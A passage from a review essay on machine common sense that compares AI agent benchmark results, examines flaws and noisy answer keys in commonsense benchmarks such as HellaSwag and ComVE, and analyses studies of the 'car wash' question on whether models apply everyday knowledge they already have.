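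They remarked that a company would probably fire an employee that bad immediately. This may be true, but Xu and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks for comparison. Some failures had more mundane causes. One agent could not close a pop-up window because it read web pages as text, while an agent that viewed them as images had less trouble. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, even though most people would find those easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers concentrate on coding and companies keep their administrative records private.

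Several newer tests help to check the prediction:

- *TheMCPCompany* (2025) adapted the same 175 tasks and tried them on newer models.
- Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, returned to a benchmark of 690 short office tasks, such as booking a meeting or updating a customer's record.
- *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer workflows, some lasting more than two hours. The company Snorkel AI lists more recent results for it.
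- *EverydayBench* (2026) covers 77 everyday digital tasks in which agents look things up, compare, plan and analyse. An agent passes only if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of its work falls below a set minimum.

| Tasks | Earlier best | Latest best |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 24.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 40.0% with a browser (GPT-5, 2025); 48.0% with the right tools supplied (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
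| WorkBench | 43% (GPT-4, 2024) | 97.7% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 20% (June 2026) | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5, later in 2026) |
| EverydayBench | None | 54.5% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026) |

The best success rate on the tasks that Marcus and Davis cited rose by at least two-thirds within a year. Part of the agents' earlier trouble came from how they used the software. When *TheMCPCompany* gave OpenAI's o3 the exact tools for each task instead of a web browser, the model's success rate rose from 22.9% to 40.6%. The model was the same, so at least some of its failures with the browser were not due to a lack of common sense.

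The WorkBench result needs some correction because Styles and Miller fixed faults in the tasks and answer key, which raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% when they ran it the same way on both versions. The answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because several models from 2025 and 2026 could also have been trained on the answers and still scored 60 to 70%.

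Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. In Styles and Miller's figures, Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the tasks and did harm in 1.9%, so about four in five of its failures were harmful. These figures do not support their conclusion that the best agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

Some of the remaining mistakes are very simple. One agent was asked to book a meeting if a colleague had overdue tasks. It booked the meeting even though the unfinished tasks were due that day and so were not yet overdue. Another agent received five search results and treated them as the full set, although five was the most the tool would return, according to its instructions.

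Longer, messier tasks are much harder for agents. In the original *OSWorld 2.0* tests, two leading models completed 20 to 24% of tasks that took less than 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those taking 137 to 163 minutes. The strongest agents scored 41 to 54% with partial credit, so they often did much of a task without finishing it.

Scores can fall on longer tasks even if an agent has no particular problem keeping track of things. An agent with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake in every ten minutes would finish 81% of 40-minute tasks but only 46% of 150-minute tasks. The types of failure are better evidence for Marcus and Davis's view than the falling scores are. The models did worst when they had to infer details of the computer's state that the instructions left out, keep track of several items, resolve conflicts, or deal with changes in their surroundings. These tasks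 all involve things that persist and change over time, although they are files and records rather than physical objects.

Handling physical objects is harder still. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, which shares first place on EverydayBench, completed 87 of 182 tasks that involved handling objects. In five further tasks, it could pick up a cube, place a ball and stack cubes, but it could not insert a peg or plug in a charger. Some of these failures probably reflect poor control of movement rather than poor common sense.

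The prediction has held up only in part. Agents now work well on short, clearly specified office tasks because of better language models, reasoning training and tools, without the wholesale change that Marcus and Davis thought might be necessary. Rising SimpleBench scores suggest that common sense improved too, so they may still be right to link it to agents' performance. Their prediction holds up better for longer tasks. The best agents still fail nearly half of everyday digital tasks and more than half of long workflows, often for reasons similar to those in the essay.

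### Common sense when routine fails

Brachman and Levesque have a separate objection, which would apply even if researchers overcame every obstacle on the 2015 list. They think the field has concentrated on what a system knows and can infer, and has neglected how the system decides to use it. One of their examples is a demonstration in which Cyc drew complicated inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*. With more facts or a faster reasoner, Cyc would still have had no use for the answer, and a person would still have chosen the question and the limits of the task.

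People use common sense when a routine breaks down. To do the same, a machine would have to notice that its routine no longer fits, recall the right experience, and recognise when to try something else or think more carefully. Brachman and Levesque follow the psychologist Kenneth Hammond in placing common sense between intuition and analysis. They doubt that it fits neatly into either the fast or the slow thinking that Daniel Kahneman popularised.

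They argue that common sense needs its own science, which would cover five subjects:

- **knowledge**: how people remember and generalise experiences so that the relevant ones come to mind
- **reasoning**: quick and plausible inference, including analogy and rough planning
- **architecture**: what triggers common sense, what directs attention, and when slower analysis takes over
- **learning**: how a machine could learn general knowledge and how to use it, and whether people could teach it common sense later
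- **explanation and advice**: how a system could give reasons for what it does and accept correction.

The last subject reflects their worry about self-driving cars, which in the early 2020s made silly mistakes and could not explain them or take advice from the people inside.

Part of this criticism, including the label "fact calculator", no longer fits today's agents. They pursue a goal, use their conclusions to choose the next action and take corrections in plain English. But they perform less well when a plan breaks down. *TheMCPCompany* also tested six models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The best completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a virtual machine, but no model completed more than one of seven tasks that required it to combine several steps or find a fault.

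When a model had used up its allowance in one region, it did not try another region or another kind of service. Models assumed that a fault had its most common cause, and often did not check whether their repair had worked. Yet in the simpler office tasks they often looked for faults systematically, tested their work and tried alternatives. This fits Brachman and Levesque's distinction well, because the models had useful strategies but did not apply them when the situation became complicated. This was a small test of 2025 models in a specialised subject, but trying another way when the first is blocked is ordinary common sense.

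Users also partly decide when a model should think harder, since they can often choose how much effort it puts into reasoning. On *EverydayBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of tasks at low effort and 45.5% at maximum effort, but some increases in effort between those settings lowered its score. More thinking helps overall, but it doesn't reliably make up for a model's failure to recognize when a task needs more thought.

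### What happened to the recommendations

Davis and Marcus ended their 2015 review with five recommendations. Researchers followed the one calling for benchmarks most fully, although many of the new benchmarks were faulty. Nobody has published the systematic evaluation of Cyc that Davis and Marcus also asked for.

They suggested integrating careful theories of domains such as time and space with facts collected from the web. Developers instead integrated language models with search engines, databases and programs that run code. Logic is harder to add, according to Delgrande and colleagues, because it usually requires terms with exact meanings, while knowledge taken from text is vague and contains mistakes. In many combined systems, the logical part also only reasons about the neural network's output. Delgrande and colleagues would prefer systems that extract knowledge and reason with it together.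 Anand and colleagues still recommend hybrid systems in 2026.

Davis and Marcus wanted more research on forms of reasoning other than deduction, such as analogy, conjecture and finding the best explanation. Language models have acquired some of these abilities without researchers developing a separate theory of each. Anand and colleagues cite tests by Kıcıman and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well at judging which of two things causes the other, and at working out what would have happened in different circumstances. But much of the recent work on training models to reason has used mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Extending this training to subjects without such checks remains an open problem.

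The recommendation to learn from cognitive science had a more limited effect. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Machine Common Sense, part of which drew ideas from early childhood. Brachman and Levesque highlight work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who concluded that people start life with more built-in knowledge and more ways of learning than researchers had thought. The models behind the recent gains were shaped much more by training on text and in reasoning than by such findings. Psychologists have also given AI researchers little to copy. According to Marcus and Davis, psychologists have studied common sense too little, partly because it is hard to investigate with standard experiments.

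There is little sign of the separate science that Brachman and Levesque called for. Researchers mostly adopted the proposals that produced results quickly, such as benchmarks and tools, as one would expect from the sociological obstacle described in 2015.

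## Do benchmark scores measure common sense?

Much of the evidence that machines have gained common sense is rising benchmark scores. Researchers who think common sense comes with large language models see the rise as progress in everyday reasoning, while sceptics attribute it to growing skill at particular tests. Anand and colleagues note that the gains may come from "benchmark-specific structure" rather than more general reasoning ability.

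The dispute is about what psychologists call construct validity, whether a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Researchers can check this by removing the part of a question that should require common sense. If a model answers just as well without that part, its score must come from something other than common sense.

### Clues in the wording

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, examined the Winograd Schema Challenge and SWAG, a benchmark that describes a situation and offers four possible next sentences.

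Researchers swapped the two people or things that the pronoun could refer to in the Winograd schemas. In one sentence, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open, so "she" is Emma. After the swap, Janie has the ball and "she" is Janie. Three English speakers helped remove sentences that the swap made absurd, such as one in which Sam breaks both crutches and walks with ankles. That left 131 sentences, nearly half of the collection.

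If the two names in a question are swapped, the correct answer changes, and a person's answer changes with it. A model that chooses a name only because it assigns that name a higher probability will give the same answer to both versions and get one of them wrong.

| System | Right before the swap | Right after the swap | Answer changed, as it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's 14 combined models | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% |
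| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% |

These figures imply that the 14 models got both versions right for only 40 of the 131 sentences (31%), and that GPT-2 did so for 61 (47%). Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The systems were much closer to guessing by this stricter standard than by their headline scores.

Trichelair and colleagues also separated the sentences that break Levesque's rule against solving schemas by word association. In one, a map will show a building and "it is very famous", which fits buildings much better than maps. GPT-2 scored 91.9% on these sentences and 65.7% on the rest. But the rule-breaking sentences make up only 13.5% of the collection, so leaving them out lowers GPT-2's overall score by less than four points.

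SWAG had a more serious problem. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a system could rule out wrong endings by looking for signs of machine writing, such as repeated words. When Trichelair and colleagues gave BERT the four endings without the description of the situation, it still chose correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% with the description and 25% for guessing. About four-fifths of BERT's advantage over guessing therefore did not depend on knowing what had happened, though the rest did.

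### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

HellaSwag, SWAG's successor, takes its situations from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. Its developers used a stronger language model to write the wrong endings and kept those that fooled other models but not people. People scored about 95% and the best models of 2019 less than 50%. *HellaSwag* (2019) also reports that models trained on SWAG scored 28% on the WikiHow questions, barely better than guessing, a sign that they had learned to do well on SWAG without learning common sense.

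Some of the new endings were also unconvincing. One question describes a bearded man talking to a camera and making faces. In the right ending, he picks up a razor and shaves. In the wrong ones, he scrubs the floor by way of a washer and dryer, eats on a ladder, or wipes someone's face, which leads to a man playing another person's flute. A reader who saw only the endings could probably pick the right one.

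*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models HellaSwag questions in full, then without the description, and then with "Lorem ipsum" filler text in its place. On average, 68% of answers stayed the same when the description was missing, and the filler text gave similar results. Llama 3.2, a small model, repeated a right answer on 43% of questions and a wrong one on 26%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because memorised answers would nearly all be right.

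The 68% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that uses the description may still settle on the ending that looks best without it. Accuracy is easier to interpret:

| Model | Parameters | Score with the description | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 62% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 87% | 65% |

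The larger Qwen model leads the smaller one by 18 points with the description and by 14 points without it. Most of its lead therefore does not show that it is better at working out what follows from a situation, which is the harder skill HellaSwag was designed to measure. The lead may still reflect some common sense, since it takes everyday knowledge to see that shaving with a razor is more likely than eating on a ladder.

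Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the public set for flaws. It found bad grammar in about 40% of the descriptions and at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5% of the questions. In 21.1% of the questions it rated another ending just as good as the official answer, and in 4.1% it rated every ending implausible.

Some of these counts are more reliable than others. For a later version of the paper, two people labelled 100 questions, and the researchers compared their labels with those of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The people agreed with the model about grammar in the descriptions as often as they agreed with each other, roughly four times in five. But when they listed other equally good endings, their lists overlapped by only 7% with each other and 3% with the model's. The number of questions with more than one good answer is therefore very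 uncertain.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the faulty questions and many whose endings differed greatly in length, because models tended to favour long endings. They also dropped every question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the description. This left 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original set, which they released as GoldenSwag. Without the descriptions, the smaller models scored below chance on this set. This result is less impressive because the researchers had used the same models to choose which questions to drop.

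### Disputed answer keys

Even a well-written question can have a doubtful answer. Benchmark developers usually publish one answer key and seldom report how many people contributed to it or how often they disagreed. For *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected new labels to measure the disagreement.

Their larger experiment used 2,000 short sentences from a benchmark called ComVE, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". They recruited 244 crowd workers online, and five of them judged whether each sentence was plausible. The researchers then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement:

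| How the five people voted | Sentences | ChatGPT's score against the majority | ChatGPT's score against the official key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| One disagreed | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| They split three to two | 254 | 70% | 76% |

People disagreed, for example, about whether the sentence "a dog plays volleyball" was plausible. The answer key lists only one answer, so a model loses a point if it agrees with the other group.

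Carelessness explains part of the disagreement, but people probably also have real differences of opinion about some sentences. If every worker had a 9% chance of making a mistake on each sentence, all five would agree about 62% of the time, which matches the actual rate. But they would split three to two on only about 7% of the sentences, and they actually did so on 13%.

However, the audit may make ComVE look worse than it is, because the workers saw one sentence at a time, while the original task is to choose the more plausible of two similar sentences. Someone choosing between a sentence about a dog playing volleyball and one about a man playing volleyball would hesitate less than someone judging one of them alone.

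In a smaller experiment, six researchers and doctoral students labelled questions from another benchmark, TG-CSR. Kejriwal and colleagues analysed the labels with two measures adapted from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Level noise is how much people differ in overall strictness, measured by the standard deviation of their average ratings. Pattern noise is how much they disagree about particular questions. With ratings from 0 to 1, level noise was mostly below 0.07, while pattern noise was 0.22 to 0.23. The annotators were about equally strict overall but rejected different answers. Better instructions can reduce differences in strictness. Switching from a four-point scale to true or false cut level noise on questions about bad weather from 0.16 to 0.05, but hardly changed pattern noise.

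Kejriwal and colleagues scored each annotator against the majority of the other five, and the results usually had a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. Part of this margin comes from the limited number of questions rather than from disagreement among annotators. Even so, a lead of one or two points on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model has more common sense than another.

### Is there one right answer?

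The audit treats disagreement as noise around an answer that most people would accept. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) argue that people often disagree about what is obvious, so a benchmark may only measure how closely a model agrees with the person who wrote the answer key.

They used ratings of 4,407 English statements by 2,046 people, each of whom rated 50. For each statement, people said whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. Of those who saw "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and all expected most others to agree. But only 12 of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

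Without an answer key, Nguyen and colleagues scored each person and each of 35 language models against the majority:

```
consensus         = share of statements on which the respondent's
                    own view matches the majority view
awareness         = share of statements on which the respondent
                    correctly predicts the majority view
commonsensicality = square root of (consensus × awareness)
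```

Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with the statement about showing up but predicted that most people would agree. This lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score.

The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, which was higher than the scores of 64.5% of the people. More than two-thirds of the models scored below the median person. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points, but some small open models scored as high as GPT-4 or higher. The scores had no clear relationship with users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons of models.

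Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a population. For example, they treated a 90% probability of "yes" as 90% of the simulated population agreeing. They then compared how much agreement each statement produced in the simulated population and among real people. The correlation was at most 0.43, compared with 0.60 between different groups of people, so even agreement in one human group only moderately predicts agreement in another.

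This is strong evidence against treating every answer key as correct, but weaker evidence that common sense has no shared core. The collection includes aphorisms, and people who disagree about the secret of success may still agree that a dropped glass will break. People agreed much more often on simple, literal statements than on figures of speech. If commonsense knowledge is what nearly all adults share, a statement that divides people evenly is not part of it, and a test should leave it out or score it separately. The crowd workers were unanimous on more than 60% of the ComVE sentences, so plenty of questions would remain.

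### Do the scores predict anything else?

A benchmark with flawed questions can still be useful if models that score high on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Psychologists call this criterion validity, and Gevers and Daelemans tested for it in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026).

They chose four popular benchmarks: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and Social IQA, which covers people's motives and reactions. They added a repaired version of each. GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQA leave out bad questions, while WinoWhat and a new version of PIQA reword the originals. They ran all eight on 23 open models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and then tested the same models on eight other tasks:

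| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Did commonsense scores help to predict results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone with a mistaken belief will think or do | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether the events in a story are physically possible | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Somewhat |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Somewhat |
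| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker is using | 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

For the last column, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the results of a sixth, repeating this so that each family was left out once. They first used only model size and scores on three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science, then added the commonsense scores. They measured the predictions with R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, which is negative when the formula does worse than predicting the average for every model. Adding the commonsense scores raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP, but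 it stayed negative for SARC7 and CEI.

Model rankings on the benchmarks also matched those on the tasks only weakly. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaged over the eight tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for PIQA. A typical model moved about six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with an average of 7.7 places if the 23 models were ordered at random. A benchmark ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model will be best at something else.

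Repairing the benchmarks did not make them reliably better predictors. Three of the repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did. WinoWhat changed the ranking but was a worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.35 with False Beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande.

The benchmarks also did not seem to measure the separate abilities they were described as measuring. Overall, their scores correlated less strongly with tasks on their own subject than with tasks on other subjects, although Social IQA should predict social tasks best and PIQA physical ones. Scores on the mathematics benchmark also predicted performance on False Beliefs. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the three other benchmarks, none of the correlations between commonsense scores and tasks remained statistically significant. The benchmarks probably measure general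 ability in part.

The study tested models from 2022 to 2024, so its findings may not hold for current ones. Some of its tasks also have too few questions to be a fair test. CEI has only 31, which gives each score a margin of error of up to 18 points either way, and no benchmark could predict such a noisy result well. The positive results are therefore more informative than the negative ones. A high score on these benchmarks is some evidence that a model can keep track of someone's mistaken belief or notice an impossible event, but it gives little reason to assume that the model will understand hints or sarcasm.

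### How faulty questions hide ability

So far the faults have mostly made models look better than they are, but they can also make models look worse. If the official answer is wrong or no better than another option, a model with perfect common sense will lose points. This matters more as models improve, because a weak model would have missed many of those questions anyway.

Faulty questions in HellaSwag lower some models' scores and raise others'. In the later version of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model scored 92% overall when it was shown all four endings at once. It scored 93% on questions with a fault in a wrong ending, but only 67% on those where the official answer did not make sense in the situation. In the first version, every model's score rose when the researchers also accepted endings that Claude rated as equally good. On GoldenSwag, a filtered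 subset of HellaSwag, the larger models scored higher and the smaller ones lower, which shows that faulty questions had made the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it was.

It is hard to calculate how much the faults limit the best models' scores. If Claude was right that 21.1% of HellaSwag questions have at least two equally good answers, a perfect reasoner choosing between them at random would lose about half of those points and score no more than 89%. Qwen scored 92%, so either Claude counted too many ties or Qwen picked the official answer using clues unrelated to common sense. Both explanations are plausible, since people hardly agreed on the ties and a model could often answer without the description.

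The ComVE results support the same reply to the sceptics. ChatGPT scored 95% on the sentences people agreed on unanimously. Weighting its three results by the number of sentences in each group gives about 91% overall, so its apparent error rate would fall by nearly half, from about 9% to 5%, if the test contained only undisputed sentences.

This reply is a good reason not to treat the last few missing points on an old benchmark as a lack of common sense, but it does not show that the points a model did score come from common sense. Large gains on these benchmarks are still evidence of progress, because models do better with the descriptions than without them and the scores predict some other abilities. However, much of a gain may reflect better general language ability, and small differences in score mean very little.

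### Building a better test

Some improvements to benchmarks are straightforward. Chizhov and colleagues recommend correct grammar throughout, wrong answers that make sense on their own and are wrong only in context, a right answer that is clearly better than the rest, and answers of similar length. Kejriwal and colleagues ask developers to publish every annotator's labels instead of a single answer key, to show which questions people dispute. SimpleBench keeps questions secret to stop models from learning them, which conflicts with this proposal and makes the answer key hard for outsiders to check.

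Most developers collect questions without a theory of what common sense includes, so a high score may cover only the topics the question writers happened to think of. Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, tried to avoid this with TG-CSR, the benchmark that the six annotators labelled in the audit.

TG-CSR draws on a theory by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who studied the plans people make in ten fields and collected 988 concepts that all ten share. They grouped these concepts into 48 areas, of which TG-CSR uses nine: time, space, physical objects, quantities, activities, goals, scheduling, states of the world and emotions. Its developers chose the first eight because annotators in an earlier experiment had found them relatively easy to tell apart, and added emotions to cover at least one aspect of psychology.

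Each set of questions is about one situation. In the first, Chloe is planning a three-week trip to Europe with friends. One question is how she felt after removing the French destinations. The model gets ten possible answers, including "sad", "frustrated" and "delighted", and must accept or reject each one. More than one answer can be right, so a model cannot succeed just by picking the least bad option. The developers released only a few examples with answers, so that models would have little chance to learn patterns specific to the test.

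The score combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Random answers scored 35% and people scored 79.9%. The best model that Santos and colleagues tried in 2022 scored 60.3%, and another scored zero. Models tended to reject nearly everything, which would have earned a respectable score if the developers had only counted correct answers. In 2024, Kejriwal and colleagues still knew of no language model that had scored above 80%.

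The human score is low for a test of what everyone knows. It measures how well each annotator's answers match the majority view of the others, so even people who wrote or studied such questions for a living often disagreed. The developers had already removed questions they could not agree on. They had argued about what to pack first in a suitcase and whether wine belongs at a picnic, which depends on local law as well as taste. They suspected that common sense is more general than such questions allow. For example, nearly everyone would bring a drink to a picnic, but they would choose different drinks.

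The theory also did not always make clear which category a question belonged to. A question about when Chloe should do something could be answered with "10 a.m.", which is a time, or "after breakfast", which is an activity. The developers classified each question by the type of answer it required. This kept the categories consistent, but they accepted that it was a practical rule and not part of the theory.

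TG-CSR is also small. The first set has 331 question-answer pairs but only about 30 separate questions, and 39 of the theory's 48 areas are missing. The theory lists topics to cover, but not how often each comes up in daily life. Even a version covering all 48 areas would therefore not be the representative sample that Davis found lacking when he considered how to evaluate Cyc.

Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023) did follow the advice about disagreement in *TG-CSR*, publishing the individual labels of all six annotators so that other researchers can drop the disputed answers or build a different key. The next step would be to test whether a model's score on time or emotions predicts how well it handles those subjects elsewhere. The results for Social IQA and PIQA suggest that giving a test a sensible name doesn't guarantee this.

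## Do models lack everyday knowledge, or fail to use it?

A model can get an everyday question wrong because it never learned the relevant fact, or because it learned the fact but did not apply it. Benchmark scores do not distinguish between these two causes, which need different remedies. More training text or a store of everyday facts could fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model that already has the fact needs to get better at recognising when it applies.

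To find out whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it, researchers can ask for the fact separately, include it in the question, or change the question so that the fact no longer matters and check whether the answer changes. In 2026 they tried all three methods, often on variations of one simple question.

### The car wash question

If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon by a user who had put it to four chatbots. All four recommended walking, overlooking that the car has to be at the car wash too. Some commenters linked this to the frame problem, since the chatbots had missed a relevant fact that nobody had stated.

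Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to language models and tools for supplying them with context. Opper asked 53 models to choose between "walk" and "drive" and to give their reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Opper has a commercial interest in the result because it presents context tools as part of the remedy, but it has published the data.

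The reason given in most wrong answers was that walking such a short distance saves fuel. Some wrong answers came very close to the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 observed that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. Right answers could also rest on the wrong reasons. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

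The data company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people for Opper, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the models did better. The other 2,850 people surely knew that a car wash needs a car. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of their answers, because if everyone who paid attention chose driving, 57% of the participants must have picked at random. Many people probably made the same mistake as the models or understood the question differently.

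One objection is that the question is underspecified because it leaves out where the car is. The speaker might have already left it at the car wash, or might only want to ask about prices. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. Its benchmark was meant to contain only questions with a clear answer, and the team dropped 15 candidates that failed checks by human raters even after a rewrite. A car wash question appears to be among them, but the raters also judged how natural the wording was, so it may have failed for another reason.

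The objection helps explain why people disagreed, but it is a weak defence of the models. Someone who asks whether to drive presumably has the car nearby. The models also justified walking by the short distance, not by supposing the car was already at the car wash.

### Does the unstated condition decide the answer?

A model that nearly always recommends driving would answer correctly even if it did not take the car into account, so Li and colleagues measured how the answer changes with distance. It makes sense to walk 50 metres to buy coffee but to drive 50 kilometres, whereas distance should make no difference when the trip is to wash a car.

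They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each question, they recorded how probable the model considered "walk" and "drive" as its final answer, and calculated the log-odds:

```
score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")
```

A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. A score of +2.2, for example, means that the model considers "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive". Li and colleagues calculated scores for a car wash and a coffee shop at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with two possible patterns:

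```
The condition decides the answer:
    car wash score < 0 at every distance (a flat curve)

The condition is one influence among several:
    car wash score ≈ coffee shop score + a constant shift
```

None of the seven models produced the flat curve. In each, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1.

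| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | First favours driving to the coffee shop | First favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Not within 100 km | 3 km |
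| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Six of the models favoured walking when the car wash was 100 metres away, however the researchers phrased the question. Across this question and similar ones about refuelling a car and replacing a flat tyre, these six got only 9 of 108 right.

The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving to the car wash at every distance and got 16 of 18 questions right. But its preference also varied with distance. It only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. The same model did badly when it had to write out its answers, getting one of ten tries right in Opper's test and 32% right on a broader set of questions in which something has to be at the destination.

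The downward shift suggests that the models do connect washing a car with driving, but that the short distance usually outweighs the connection. But the cause may be simpler, since the word "car" could make "drive" more probable without any understanding of car washes. When Li and colleagues changed only the purpose of the trip, the scores moved less than when they changed the distance, and in no consistent direction. The method also didn't let the models reason in writing, so it measured something like a first reaction.

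A second experiment avoids some of these problems. CORE-100 consists of 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry, which reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. In July 2026, Li and colleagues gave the questions to ten models and calculated what they call selectivity:

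```
selectivity =  how often the model acts on the condition when it applies
             − how often it does so when the condition does not apply
```

A model that always chose driving would score 0, and a perfect model would score 1.

| | Acts on the condition when it applies | Acts on it when it does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
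| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, although the human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which questions to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it also acted on absent conditions almost a fifth of the time. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since a model that knows a couch is too heavy to carry surely also knows that most lamps are not.

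The models most often failed to notice a condition in questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. The ten models got 73% of these right on average, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 got 47% right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

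Li and colleagues also varied how tempting the wrong answer was. In 19 scenarios from their broader benchmark, average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading detail became weaker, for example when the car wash moved from 50 metres away to two miles. The models needed the same knowledge in both versions, so the extra errors look like a failure to use it. But a model might answer "drive" at two miles because of the distance alone, without accounting for the need to bring the car, which could explain some of the improvement.

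### Asking for the fact separately

A more direct approach is to take a question that a model got wrong and check whether the model lacked the fact it needed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 impossible requests. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests also contain prices, times and distances that suggest a calculation is needed. Wu and colleagues call the tendency to focus on such details and overlook an unstated requirement "salience bias".

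The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. These scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that strong models had already failed. They selected the requests using four of the 12 tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The scoring was also strict, because an answer that identified the problem but still did the calculation counted as a failure, though a user might find it helpful.

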